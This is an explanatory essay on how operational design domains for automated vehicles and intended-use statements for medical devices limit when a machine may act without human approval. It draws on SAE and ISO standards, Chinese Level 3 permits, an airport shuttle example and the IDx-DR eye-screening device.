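# Operational Design Domains and Intended-Use Statements as Limits on Automation Authority

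## What it means to limit authority to stated conditions

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, for which a manufacturer designs a driving automation system. An intended-use statement is a manufacturer's declaration of what a medical device is for. The two come from different industries and bodies of law, but both set out the conditions under which a machine may act without a person approving what it does.

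Automation authority is a system's permission to act, or to issue a decision that takes effect, without a person approving each case. A program that recommends loan refusals to a bank officer has no such authority, but it has a good deal once its refusals go straight to the applicants. Any stated set of conditions that limits this authority can be called an envelope.

### Authority, capability and responsibility

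People often confuse a system's capability, meaning what it can do, with its authority, meaning what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that human organisations routinely distinguish the two. For example, an employee may be able to do a job alone but still have to ask first. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, wrote their framework for AI agents, meaning software that plans and takes actions towards a goal. Reviewers first place an agent on a five-step scale of capability, which caps the authority it could have. They then ask whether the risk at a given level of authority is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the agent should not go into use as it stands. Two equally capable agents can receive very different permissions, depending largely on whether anyone can undo their actions.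 A programmer can reverse a coding agent's change to a software repository, while a command to an industrial chemical process may have irreversible effects.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reach a similar view from the design side. They treat autonomy as a design choice, namely the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day. A developer can therefore give a weak system a lot of authority by narrowing its task until few errors are possible.

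Zheng and colleagues accept this in principle, but their table limits a system's authority to the level that matches its capability, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. The automatic train between two airport terminals would probably score near the bottom of their capability scale, yet it carries passengers with nobody supervising each trip.

Responsibility is a separate matter again, and concerns who answers for the outcome. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that humans and machines can both have ability and authority but that only humans can have responsibility. They also adopt a rule about how the three should line up:

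responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to control. This rule is easy to break without noticing. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, for example, but a manager who merely signs off on a program's recommendations has lost the ability to exercise that authority. The rule also implies that when a machine gains authority, all responsibility stays with people, though not necessarily with the people who used to approve each case.

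### Driving levels and their domains

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), prepared jointly with the standards body ISO, sets out the best-known scale of automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures and limits, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, so anyone on board is a passenger. Levels 1 to 4 all have a limited operational design domain. Level 5 removes that limit, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could.

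SAE International acknowledges that its driving automation scale is a simplification, because it uses one number for both what a system does and the conditions in which it does it, which are independent. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore has to give both the level and the operational design domain.

Level 3 systems permitted in China operate under very different conditions. According to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025), the government approved two models in December 2025. One, from Changan, drives itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic, on selected roads in Chongqing. The other, from Arcfox, does so at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. A year later, BYD obtained a permit to test a Level 3 system at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3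 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Because all three systems are Level 3, a buyer who knew only the level could not tell whether a car could drive itself at motorway speed or only in a traffic jam.

A system at a lower level of automation can be harder to engineer than one at a higher level. SAE International notes that airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed path and barriers keep everything else out of it. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to meet a far higher technical standard.

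The manufacturer assigns the level to express a design intention, so the level does not measure authority either. No set of tests can conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver has orders to supervise it and step in, though it then has almost no authority. BYD's permit is likewise for road testing, and TechNode quotes a company executive's estimate that commercial Level 3 driving could arrive in 2028.

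### Evidence and the conditions it covers

In practice, validation justifies the step from a design intention to permission. It means gathering evidence that a system performs acceptably under specified conditions. If engineers stop a shuttle two hundred times on dry asphalt and it halts within the required distance every time, they have good evidence about its braking on that surface but very little about its braking on ice. They can test it on ice or write "no ice" into the conditions of use. Hawkins recommends the second option more generally in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers from a safety programme at the University of York. If a manufacturer cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within the conditions it has defined, it may need to restrict them further.

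The kind of test matters as well as the conditions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for AI systems that help engineers run large online services and repair failures. A benchmark of prepared data can be used to compare the accuracy of different methods, but it does not establish how a system will behave in naturally occurring failures. Replaying old incidents is more realistic, though the testers have the benefit of hindsight. Deployment shows that people use the system, but not that it helps. Only a controlled comparison in live operation that measures recovery and harmful side effects can establish how the system affects outcomes.

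Zhao and colleagues then audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only give advice, six can investigate but change nothing, and two can alter the services they manage, but only through restricted sets of actions. The evidence for giving those two even this much authority is still fairly thin. One has been evaluated in a user study and the other in trials on test installations, but neither has been evaluated in a controlled comparison in live operation.

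Evidence can also lose its relevance after testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it processes in use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. An employer trains a program to score video interviews, using recordings of its current employees and their annual performance reviews, and then runs it on job applicants. Applicants are a much more mixed group than the people the firm has already chosen to hire, so the program may be scoring kinds of people who were absent from its training data. Its scores will look just as they did in testing, but the accuracy the employer measured on its own staff may not hold for applicants.

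### An envelope as a conditional permission

If evidence covers only some conditions, and conditions can change, then it makes sense to build the conditions into the permission. An envelope does this in the form of a rule:

- If all the stated conditions hold, the system may act without approval.
- If any one of them fails, authority passes to a person or the action stops.

SAE International states that a driving feature will work as designed only when every variable that defines its domain meets the design criteria. A shuttle is not authorized to continue if fog has cut visibility below the stated minimum, even if it is on the right road, at the right speed and in daylight.

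A rule of this form requires three tasks. Someone must define the conditions precisely enough that a person or a sensor can check them. Someone or something must monitor whether they still hold. When they do not, someone or something must enforce the limit by refusing to start, handing over or stopping. Hawkins divides the work for cars in nearly the same way: after defining the limits, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then returns control to a driver or reaches a safe state by itself. A weakness in any one task can make the rule fail even if the others are done well. For instance, if the definition omits a condition that affects safety, the engineers may never test for it, and even a perfectly reliable monitor will not check for it.

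The machine need not do all of these jobs. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether conditions are suitable for the system and switches it on or off. At Levels 3 and 4, the system is supposed to monitor and enforce its own limits, and to prevent anyone from engaging it outside them. In Beijing, for example, the Arcfox's automated driving works only on named sections of three expressways, and the vehicle disables it everywhere else, according to The Beijing News' *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). On an enclosed airport track, walls keep pedestrians and other vehicles out, which leaves less for sensors to monitor.

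An operational design domain resembles an aircraft's flight envelope, a set of physical limits on speed, load and attitude (the angle at which the aircraft is flying) beyond which the wings may stall or the structure may fail. Many aircraft have envelope protection, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe as a system that prevents the pilot from commanding the aircraft past its operational boundaries. The comparison is limited because envelope protection restrains the human, while an operational design domain mainly restrains the machine.

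The larger difference from an aircraft's limits is that some of an automated car's limits mark only where the evidence that the system works ends. Others are as physical as an aircraft's, such as stopping distance on ice. A car approved for one stretch of expressway might do equally well on the next, and the boundary may be there only because nobody has yet demonstrated this. A system that crosses such a boundary will not necessarily fail, but the reason for trusting it without supervision no longer applies, and this is harder to notice than a stall.

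Some limits reflect business or moral judgments rather than physics or evidence. SAE International observes that a manufacturer may restrict a domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue or its approach to risk. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add moral limits, covering what a system ought to do as well as what it can do, and they would apply the idea well beyond cars. They concede that such limits will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. This is a serious problem for any limit that a machine is meant to enforce by itself, since software needs a condition it can check.

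### A shuttle and an eye-screening device

Limiting authority to stated conditions can work out very differently in two kinds of system, the first of which is a driverless shuttle. *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (Borrás, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the airport had put two fully automated electric buses to work on its grounds without a human monitor. The stated conditions for a shuttle like this might include a route, a top speed and a range of weather. Conditions can change while the shuttle is moving, within seconds if a sudden downpour begins. If they no longer fall within the stated limits, the shuttle has to stop itself because there is no driver on board to take over, and a bus stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

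The other is a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. The device's software analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient should see a specialist. If no clinician examines the photographs first, the software has authority over that decision, within the limits of an intended-use statement that covers, among other things, which patients the device is for. Staff can check most of the conditions before anyone takes a photograph. There is no emergency if one of them fails, because the device gives no result and a specialist examines the patient instead. The danger is that someone uses the device on a patient it is not intended for and it gives a result anyway. This error is harder to notice than a shuttle stopping in the wrong place,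 because a patient who wrongly gets the all-clear goes home and may not have the retina examined again for a year or more.

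## The operational design domain in automated driving

Standards bodies have worked out the operational design domain, or ODD, in most detail for road vehicles. SAE International defines it as the conditions in which a system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The definition's examples include limits on the environment, location and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The list is not exhaustive, so a manufacturer can add any other condition it thinks relevant.

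Each automated feature of a vehicle has a single ODD, which can contain many conditions. A car with one feature for motorways and another for parking therefore has two ODDs. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless lorry that collects parts from a seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is limited to daytime driving within the port and on the prescribed roads.

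The term "operational design domain" is about a decade old. SAE International used "driving mode" instead in the first version of its driving taxonomy, issued in 2014. It now advises against "driving mode" because the phrase is imprecise and leaves out many relevant conditions. According to DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French transport ministry document, the wording in the taxonomy's 2018 edition comes from a 2016 US Department of Transportation definition. That definition named road types, speeds and environmental conditions such as weather, and ended with a catch-all for other constraints.

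It can be hard to decide whether a vehicle has left its ODD. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the feature relies on other information, such as its map and the vehicle ahead, and keeps driving. When they disappear for longer, it prompts the person on board to take over. The lane-line condition fails in both cases, but SAE International does not necessarily count a brief lapse as an exit, and leaves the system to determine when a change needs a response. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that every condition must hold. One solution is to include the permitted duration in the condition. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying an ODD, gives the example of a two-minute limit on heavy rain.

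### The ISO taxonomy

ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for operating conditions. It arranges them in a hierarchy with the same three branches that Khastgir (2020) set out for the British Standards Institution in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*.

| Branch | What it covers | Sample attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery elements | Anything with a fixed location | School zones, road types, curves, lane widths and markings, signs, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
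| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and data links | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, smoke, daylight, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Anything that moves | Other vehicles, pedestrians, animals, and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed |

Drawbridges and traffic lights count as scenery, even though they move or change signals, because they stay in the same place.

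ISO calls for an objective measure for every attribute, and Khastgir supplies many of them. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. It is day when the surrounding light exceeds 2,000 lux and night when it is below 1 lux. Rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir also requires the period and area over which it is averaged. For example, an airport's rain gauge might show 2 millimetres an hour while a much heavier burst falls on a vehicle at the other end of the site.

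ISO leaves the actual limits to the manufacturer, who can also add attributes that the taxonomy lacks. The standard does not cover basic procedures for testing the attributes or requirements for monitoring them. ISO expects an automated vehicle to compare its surroundings with its ODD early enough to anticipate a limit, but it does not specify which sensor should measure rain, how accurately or how often. Two manufacturers could therefore publish the same rain limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour even if one uses a precise rain sensor and the other estimates rainfall from the speed of the windscreen wipers. ISO covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex rather than in the main taxonomy, under the broader term "operational design conditions".

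A shared vocabulary also lets software use an ODD directly. ASAM, an association that sets technical standards for the car industry, released OpenODD in April 2025. OpenODD is a set of machine-readable formats with rules for including and excluding conditions (ASAM, 2025).

### A shuttle's domain as a formula

Suppose a manufacturer builds a driverless shuttle for an airport and limits it to mapped roads, low speed, light rain and daylight. Its ODD could be written as follows, where ∧ means "and":

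ODD = (road is on the approved map) ∧ (speed ≤ 25 km/h) ∧ (rain ≤ 2.5 mm/h) ∧ (light > 2,000 lux)

Rain is measured as the average over one minute at the vehicle. The shuttle is inside its ODD only when all four conditions are true. It has some control over two of them, because it can brake and choose its route, but it cannot control rain or nightfall.

The formula describes what the manufacturer designed the shuttle for, and people easily confuse this with several related things. One is the target operational domain, which is ISO's term for the real conditions in the place where a vehicle will work. At this airport they include thunderstorms and dark winter afternoons, both of which are outside the ODD. If D is the set of conditions in the ODD and T is the set in the target domain, there are two kinds of mismatch:

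- T \ D contains the conditions that occur at the airport but are outside the ODD, such as a thunderstorm. The airport needs some other arrangement for these, such as stopping the service.
- D \ T contains the conditions that the shuttle was built for but will not meet there. These do no harm, though the manufacturer may have paid for capability that the airport does not need.

ISO is not quite consistent about how the ODD should relate to the target domain. It says that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but also that the ODD can generally be expected to cover the whole target domain. The two statements are compatible if full coverage is the aim and ODDs usually fall short of it. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, so it wants vehicles to have a fallback.

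The ODD also differs from the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, which ISO calls the current operational domain. At noon these might be a mapped road, 20 km/h, no rain and 30,000 lux. If a shower begins, the current conditions change but the ODD does not. Engineers sometimes confuse the two. In *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, Shakeri asks what "ODD monitoring" monitors. Shakeri also points out that the ODD taxonomies in the standards classify operating conditions in general. The same vocabulary can therefore describe what the manufacturer designed for, what the airport is like and what is happening now, which makes it possible to compare them.

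A test scenario adds events and behaviour to a set of conditions. "Light rain on a mapped road" could be part of an ODD, while "a child runs out from behind a parked bus as the shuttle approaches in light rain" is a scenario. One ODD can allow any number of scenarios. ISO also recommends testing some scenarios outside the ODD, for instance to check that the vehicle will not start there.

Finally, a system's ODD can differ from the conditions it can handle. The shuttle might drive well in 4 millimetres of rain an hour, which is outside its ODD, and might fail to detect a cyclist against a low sun, which is within it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw this distinction for machine-learning models, separating the inputs that meet the stated conditions from the inputs on which the model is accurate enough,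 known as the model's scope. It is usually possible to recognise an input that breaks the stated conditions, but much harder to find the inputs within them that will make the model fail.

### An attribute nobody listed

The shuttle's formula is easy to apply in many cases. On a mapped road at noon, at 20 km/h and in dry weather, the shuttle is inside its ODD. If rain begins to fall at 4 millimetres an hour, the shuttle is outside it, whatever the other conditions. The formula is harder to apply if, in dry weather, a grass fire beside the runway sends smoke across the road. The road is still on the map, the speed and rainfall are within their limits, and it is bright enough to count as day, but the manufacturer never mentioned smoke.

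*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, describes two kinds of definition that differ in how they treat conditions they omit. A permissive definition lists what is forbidden and allows everything else, while a restrictive definition allows only what it lists.

Taken literally, a restrictive reading of the formula would keep the shuttle parked even on a fine day, because the formula mentions neither pedestrians nor wind. A restrictive definition has to list ordinary things too. Suppose, then, that the manufacturer has also listed cars, cyclists, pedestrians and moderate wind as allowed, but not smoke. The two readings now agree on everything except the smoke:

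| Situation | Permissive reading | Restrictive reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, noon, mapped road, 20 km/h | Inside the ODD | Inside the ODD |
| The same, with rain at 4 mm/h | Outside | Outside |
| The same as at noon, with smoke across the road | Inside | Outside |

The standard vocabulary includes smoke, which Khastgir lists alongside fog, dust and volcanic ash, but it lacks entries for some things, such as a drone hovering over the road. Connected Places Catapult classes such things as outside a restrictive ODD but undefined under a permissive one, because the manufacturer had no word for excluding them. It proposes adding an "other" category at each level of the hierarchy, so that a manufacturer can explicitly allow or forbid whatever the vocabulary lacks.

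The restrictive reading fits SAE International's definition better, as Connected Places Catapult argues, because a manufacturer is unlikely to have specifically designed a vehicle for something it did not foresee. It also limits permission to conditions for which there is evidence, and nobody has tested the shuttle in smoke. This reading is hard to apply on the road, because software that checks only the map, speed, rain and light will keep driving through the smoke, even if everyone agrees that it should stop.

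Published ODDs can leave unclear whether conditions they don't mention are allowed. Khastgir reproduces one from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows wind of up to 15 metres a second, rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow, by day or night. It does not mention fog or smoke. The repeated phrase "we allow" suggests a restrictive reading, which would exclude both because they are not listed, but the text does not make this explicit. Even specialists can mix up the two readings, as Connected Places Catapult does in one passage where it gives "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language.

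Restrictive definitions are not always safer than permissive ones. Suppose a new edition of the taxonomy adds an entry for electric scooters. An old permissive definition now allows scooters by default, although the manufacturer may never have designed for them. An old restrictive definition excludes them, so an engineer who uses it to select test scenarios will omit every scenario with a scooter, and the shuttle will first encounter a scooter on the road. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither kind of definition prevents such errors, and recommends tying every ODD to one edition of the vocabulary.

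### How much detail to include

A short description of an ODD covers more conditions than a long one. Under ISO's rules, a manufacturer that names a broad attribute accepts everything beneath it in the hierarchy. If the shuttle's ODD simply included "rain", it would cover a cloudburst of more than 100 millimetres an hour. A manufacturer whose vehicle can handle only light rain must therefore say so in the ODD. Such details are easily lost. In the Olympic Park trial, a checklist allows snow on the ground in "small depths only", but the written version of the same ODD allows snow without that limit.

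Broad descriptions are still useful for comparing products. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, found the ISO taxonomy too detailed for this purpose and reduced it to a six-part code covering country, road users, road type, environmental conditions, speed and any additional requirements. A journalist or regulator can see from the code that one system drives at night and another does not. To keep the code short, Betz and colleagues leave out wind and temperature, and assume that a vehicle able to use a type of road can handle all the markings, signs and surfaces usually found there. These simplifications are reasonable in a catalogue, but would be a risky basis for letting a vehicle drive itself.

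A geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, also keeps a description short, because engineers can inspect every road inside it and approve the area as a whole instead of listing each curve and junction. Connected Places Catapult expects most early Level 4 vehicles to have geofences but considers them insufficient on their own, because they don't account for weather or roadworks. Roads also change, so if the airport builds a roundabout inside the approved area, the shuttle's geofence will include a junction that nobody assessed. The ODD should therefore specify which road changes are acceptable, and any other change should count as an exit from the ODD.

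More detail also has drawbacks. Each extra condition needs evidence to justify it and a way to check it. It also makes the ODD harder to understand, which matters most when a driver has to recognise the limits. Connected Places Catapult gives the plausible example of an ODD that excludes driving at night on roads with pedestrians or cyclists, unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or there is street lighting. Software can apply this rule easily, but a driver might find it difficult on an unfamiliar road.

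Some conditions are useless even when a manufacturer defines them precisely. Connected Places Catapult proposes that the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. Daylight qualifies because sunset times are known in advance. An ODD for motorway driving could not usefully exclude being overtaken, since another car could overtake at any moment. Smoke is harder to deal with because a fire gives little warning. A manufacturer that excludes smoke from the ODD must still give the vehicle a safe way to respond when smoke appears.

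*ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that engineers have no guidance for choosing the right level of detail in an ODD. A sensible rule might be to add detail wherever the vehicle's performance changes. One entry can cover both asphalt and concrete if the shuttle brakes equally well on them, but "rain" is too broad if its cameras begin to miss pedestrians at 3 millimetres of rain an hour.

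### What ODD lists leave out

An ODD description can only cover attributes that someone has thought of, however detailed it is. Koopman and Fratrik argued in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019) that typical ODD descriptions are too simple to guide validation. Their example was the US road safety regulator's 2017 guidance, which lists road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience of autonomous vehicle projects, there can be a great many of these "other" constraints, and they are difficult to list without a lot of practice.

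One list of ODD factors has eight groups. Some factors are physical, such as electromagnetic interference and sudden changes in the terrain. Others concern information, such as how recent the map is and whether it shows a temporary traffic rule for a hurricane evacuation. Others are social, including the customary signals road users give to negotiate who goes first. A manufacturer that sells in several regions may have to allow for blue stop signs. It also has to decide which rare events the vehicle must handle, such as being stopped by the police.

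Koopman and Fratrik add three more lists, covering objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. The entries include funeral processions, chairs that residents put out to reserve a parking space, and squashed insects on a sensor. Many of these are not strictly part of an ODD, but a vehicle can meet them without leaving its ODD, so staying within the stated conditions does not by itself make the vehicle safe.

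The argument rests on the authors' professional experience. They do not report how often an omitted factor has caused a crash, so their lists do not show which omissions are most dangerous. But a few good examples are enough to show that a short list is incomplete, and they describe their own lists as almost certainly incomplete too. Later taxonomies have filled some of the gaps. Khastgir's taxonomy, published the following year, has entries for radio interference, animals and dirt on the road surface, but none for the age of the map or local customs.

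Koopman and Fratrik note that manufacturers can avoid much of the list by choosing a narrow ODD. An airport shuttle that never leaves its mapped roads, for example, need not handle toll booths or a foreign country's stop signs, though insects will still collect on its sensors.

### Combinations

Even with a complete list of attributes, a vehicle can fail in a combination of conditions that are each acceptable. The shuttle's ODD allows light rain and daylight. Late on a winter afternoon, just after a shower, the low sun may reflect off the wet road straight into the cameras. The light is above 2,000 lux and the rain is below its limit, so every part of the formula is true. Yet the engineers may never have tested the shuttle in low sun on a wet road, even if they tested it in rain under cloud and in low sun on a dry road.

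Any formula made of separate limits has this weakness, because it allows every combination of the permitted values. Suppose engineers describe the conditions with ten attributes and divide each into three bands, such as no rain, light rain and moderate rain. They can cover every band in 21 tests by starting from normal conditions and changing one attribute at a time, but there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

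Koopman and Fratrik hold that a manufacturer must either show that the vehicle handles each combination or declare it outside the intended operation. They include events, manoeuvres and faults as well as ODD factors, which makes the total far larger. They also warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. A combination that occurs in one trip in a million will arise about every ten days in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day. There are too many combinations to test individually, and Koopman and Fratrik leave the search for a manageable method that does not miss the dangerous ones to future work.

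When engineers know that two conditions interact, they can write the interaction into the ODD. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. For the shuttle, the separate limits on speed and rain might become:

(rain = 0 ∧ speed ≤ 25 km/h) ∨ (0 < rain ≤ 2.5 mm/h ∧ speed ≤ 15 km/h)

Here ∨ means "or". The new rule removes only the combination of high speed and rain from the domain. Khastgir notes that a simple checklist may not be able to express such a dependency, although a written definition can. Such rules cover only interactions that someone already knows about, so they do not help with the glare from the wet road if nobody has thought of it.

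Using rules about combinations to choose tests can also cause engineers to miss important ones without realising it. Connected Places Catapult considers a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts. A database search that excludes every scenario containing both a right turn and a roundabout would also exclude one in which the vehicle turns right at an ordinary junction and later turns left at a roundabout, both of which it should be able to do. Avoiding this error requires descriptions that link each manoeuvre to the junction where it happens, which scenario formats at the time could not readily provide.

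### The same term in aviation

European aviation guidance applies the same term to a machine-learning component, such as a program that finds the runway in a camera image, rather than to the whole aircraft or landing system. Dario and colleagues quote the definition from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. It closely follows SAE International's wording but applies to "a given AI/ML constituent".

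Engineers can set limits on position, speed and weather for a landing system. The runway program works only on images, so its limits may have to be set on the images' brightness and contrast, or on the runway's apparent size and angle. Dario and colleagues describe earlier research that translated a landing system's conditions into such image requirements. They also warn that the two sets of limits do not always match. For example, the sun could wash out the camera's picture while an aircraft is on the correct approach in clear weather. The runway program would then be outside its stated conditions even though the landing system was still within its own.

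Knowing which conditions to list is also harder for a component that has learned from examples. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, observe that descriptions of an operating domain depend on human understanding of what varies and what the limits are likely to be. People think of rain, darkness and fog, but a trained model may be just as sensitive to a pattern of shadows or a change of camera lens, which people are unlikely to list.

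## The intended-use statement for medical devices

Under medical-device law, a manufacturer must gather evidence that its device is safe and effective for the purpose it declares, and may market the device only for that purpose. The intended-use statement can include physical conditions like those in an ODD, such as a particular model of camera. But much of it specifies which patients the device is for, who may operate it and what they should do with the result.

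### Intended use, intended purpose and indications for use

In US law, a device's intended use is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Under eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a rule in the online edition of US federal regulations, evidence of this intent can include labels, advertisements, what the company's representatives tell customers, how the company designed the device and the circumstances in which it distributes it. A company therefore cannot determine a device's intended use through the label's wording alone. If it labels a program for storing chest X-rays, but its sales staff promote it to hospitals for finding tumours, finding tumours may count as an intended use.

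The company's knowledge of how customers use the device can also count as evidence of intended use. However, if doctors use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose, the company's knowledge of this does not by itself make that purpose an intended use. Intended use can also change after the manufacturer has sold the device. A distributor that intends it for a different purpose must supply labelling for that purpose.

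EU law uses the term "intended purpose", which the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines as the use that the manufacturer specifies on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The EU definition therefore covers only what the manufacturer has stated, whereas the US definition also takes into account the device's design and the company's conduct.

Much of the EU regulation depends on this definition. A device's "performance" is its ability to achieve the stated purpose, and the device must meet the safety requirements when people use it for that purpose. Advertisements must not suggest any other use. The manufacturer thus partly determines the test its device must pass. A narrow purpose requires evidence about fewer patients and tasks but also leaves fewer customers. AI devices must also comply with the EU AI Act. In *Challenges and Recommendations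 in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) found frequent complaints in the academic literature that the two laws overlap.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also uses a narrower term, "indications for use". A device's intended use is its general purpose, while its indications specify the disease or condition and the patients. For example, the FDA places the program IDx-DR in a general category of software that evaluates images of the eye to identify retinal diseases. Its indications cover only one of those diseases, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, and only one camera model.

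People often use "intended use" and "indications for use" interchangeably. *IDx-DR*, a page by the software consultancy Innolitics, gives the device's indications under the heading "Intended Use", while FDA's decision, reproduced lower on the same page, gives the identical text under "Indications for Use".

### What a full statement contains

Neither legal definition lists what a complete statement should contain. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) took six items from international standards for medical devices and looked for them in the statements of 139 AI products. The examples below come from several products.

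| Item | Example | Statements that included it (of 139) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical indication | Determining bone age and bone health | 89 |
| Part of the body | CT scans of the abdomen | 115 |
| Patient population | Women having screening mammograms | 29 |
| User | Professionals with credentials to review chest X-rays | 81 |
| Use environment | Situations where time is not critical and the patient's life is not in danger | 24 |
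| Operating principle | Helping a radiologist to find lung nodules on CT scans | 116 |

The operating principle sets the device's authority because it covers both how the software produces its output and what the user should do with that output. Suppose two manufacturers use identical code to mark possible tumours on chest scans. One could state that the program "aids a radiologist", and the other that it "issues a result without a clinician". In the first case, a radiologist examines every scan and may notice a tumour that the program missed. In the second, if the program clears a scan, the patient may go home without anyone having looked at it.

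The two statements also require different evidence. A manufacturer that sells the program as an aid needs to show that radiologists do better with it than without it. One that sells it as a replacement needs to show that the program is accurate enough on its own, and that the people who will run it can produce good scans. A manufacturer therefore can't use evidence gathered for the first statement to justify the second.

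The statement's description of the intended users also affects how much authority the device has. A statement may require someone to check every result, but the check is no safeguard if the only users are staff who cannot interpret the images.

### How complete the statements are

In March 2022, van Leeuwen and colleagues asked 87 companies for the intended-use statements of the products they had listed on AIforRadiology.com. The website covers radiology products with a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. By September they had statements for 157 of 203 products. Removing duplicates and discontinued products left 139. Only seven statements contained all six items, while 78 contained three or fewer, including one that contained none.

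The most serious omission is probably the patient population, which is missing from 110 of the 139 statements. Without it, a radiologist cannot tell from the statement whether a program is suitable for a child. The difficulty is the same as with an unlisted condition in an ODD, because a permissive reading would allow the program for patients of any age, while a strictly restrictive one would allow it for no patients at all. The use environment also matters, since a product for screening a mostly healthy population may be unsafe for patients who come to hospital with symptoms.

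Manufacturers included the operating principle more often, in 116 statements, but probably fewer of these defined the device's authority. One, for a program that measures calcium in the heart's arteries and calculates a risk, described the calculation but did not mention whether a doctor should check the result. Another was little more than a phrase about prioritising X-rays and emphasising abnormalities.

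Fifty-six statements also contained disclaimers, meaning warnings or limits on use, and van Leeuwen and colleagues judged that 13 of these conflicted with the manufacturer's claims. One chest X-ray program lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but according to its statement it is not a diagnostic device and should not help determine a patient's treatment. A doctor seems to have little other use for a list of suspected findings. The contradiction is arguably milder in the seven cases where the disclaimer was only an instruction to follow the usual standard of care, which could be a reminder that doctors remain in charge.

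The audit used statements that companies supplied to a website, and the instructions that come with a product may be more complete. The makers of 46 products did not respond, and their statements could be better or worse. Most of the 139 products were certified under an older EU directive, and the newer Medical Device Regulation may have brought a modest improvement. Patient populations appeared in 10 of the 32 statements for products certified under the regulation, compared with 19 of the other 107. The UK's medical-device regulator has nevertheless called vague intended purposes a "common issue" and has published guidance on how to write an intended purpose.

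### The limits of an eye-screening device

IDx-DR has a much fuller intended-use statement than most of the products in the audit. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the device as LumineticsCore. The device detects diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes, when it is "more than mild". This includes any case of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

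The device is for health care providers to use on adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not with diabetic retinopathy. FDA's decision refers only to "adults", but the *Indications for Use* from the device's maker, Digital Diagnostics, specifies people aged 22 or older. The company also excludes patients who are pregnant, who have blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct, who have been diagnosed with certain other eye diseases, or who have a history of laser treatment.

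The photographs must also come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, and must be in colour and in focus. In its warnings, FDA forbids using scanned copies of photographs or using the device to diagnose diabetes, and advises that patients still need separate checks for glaucoma.

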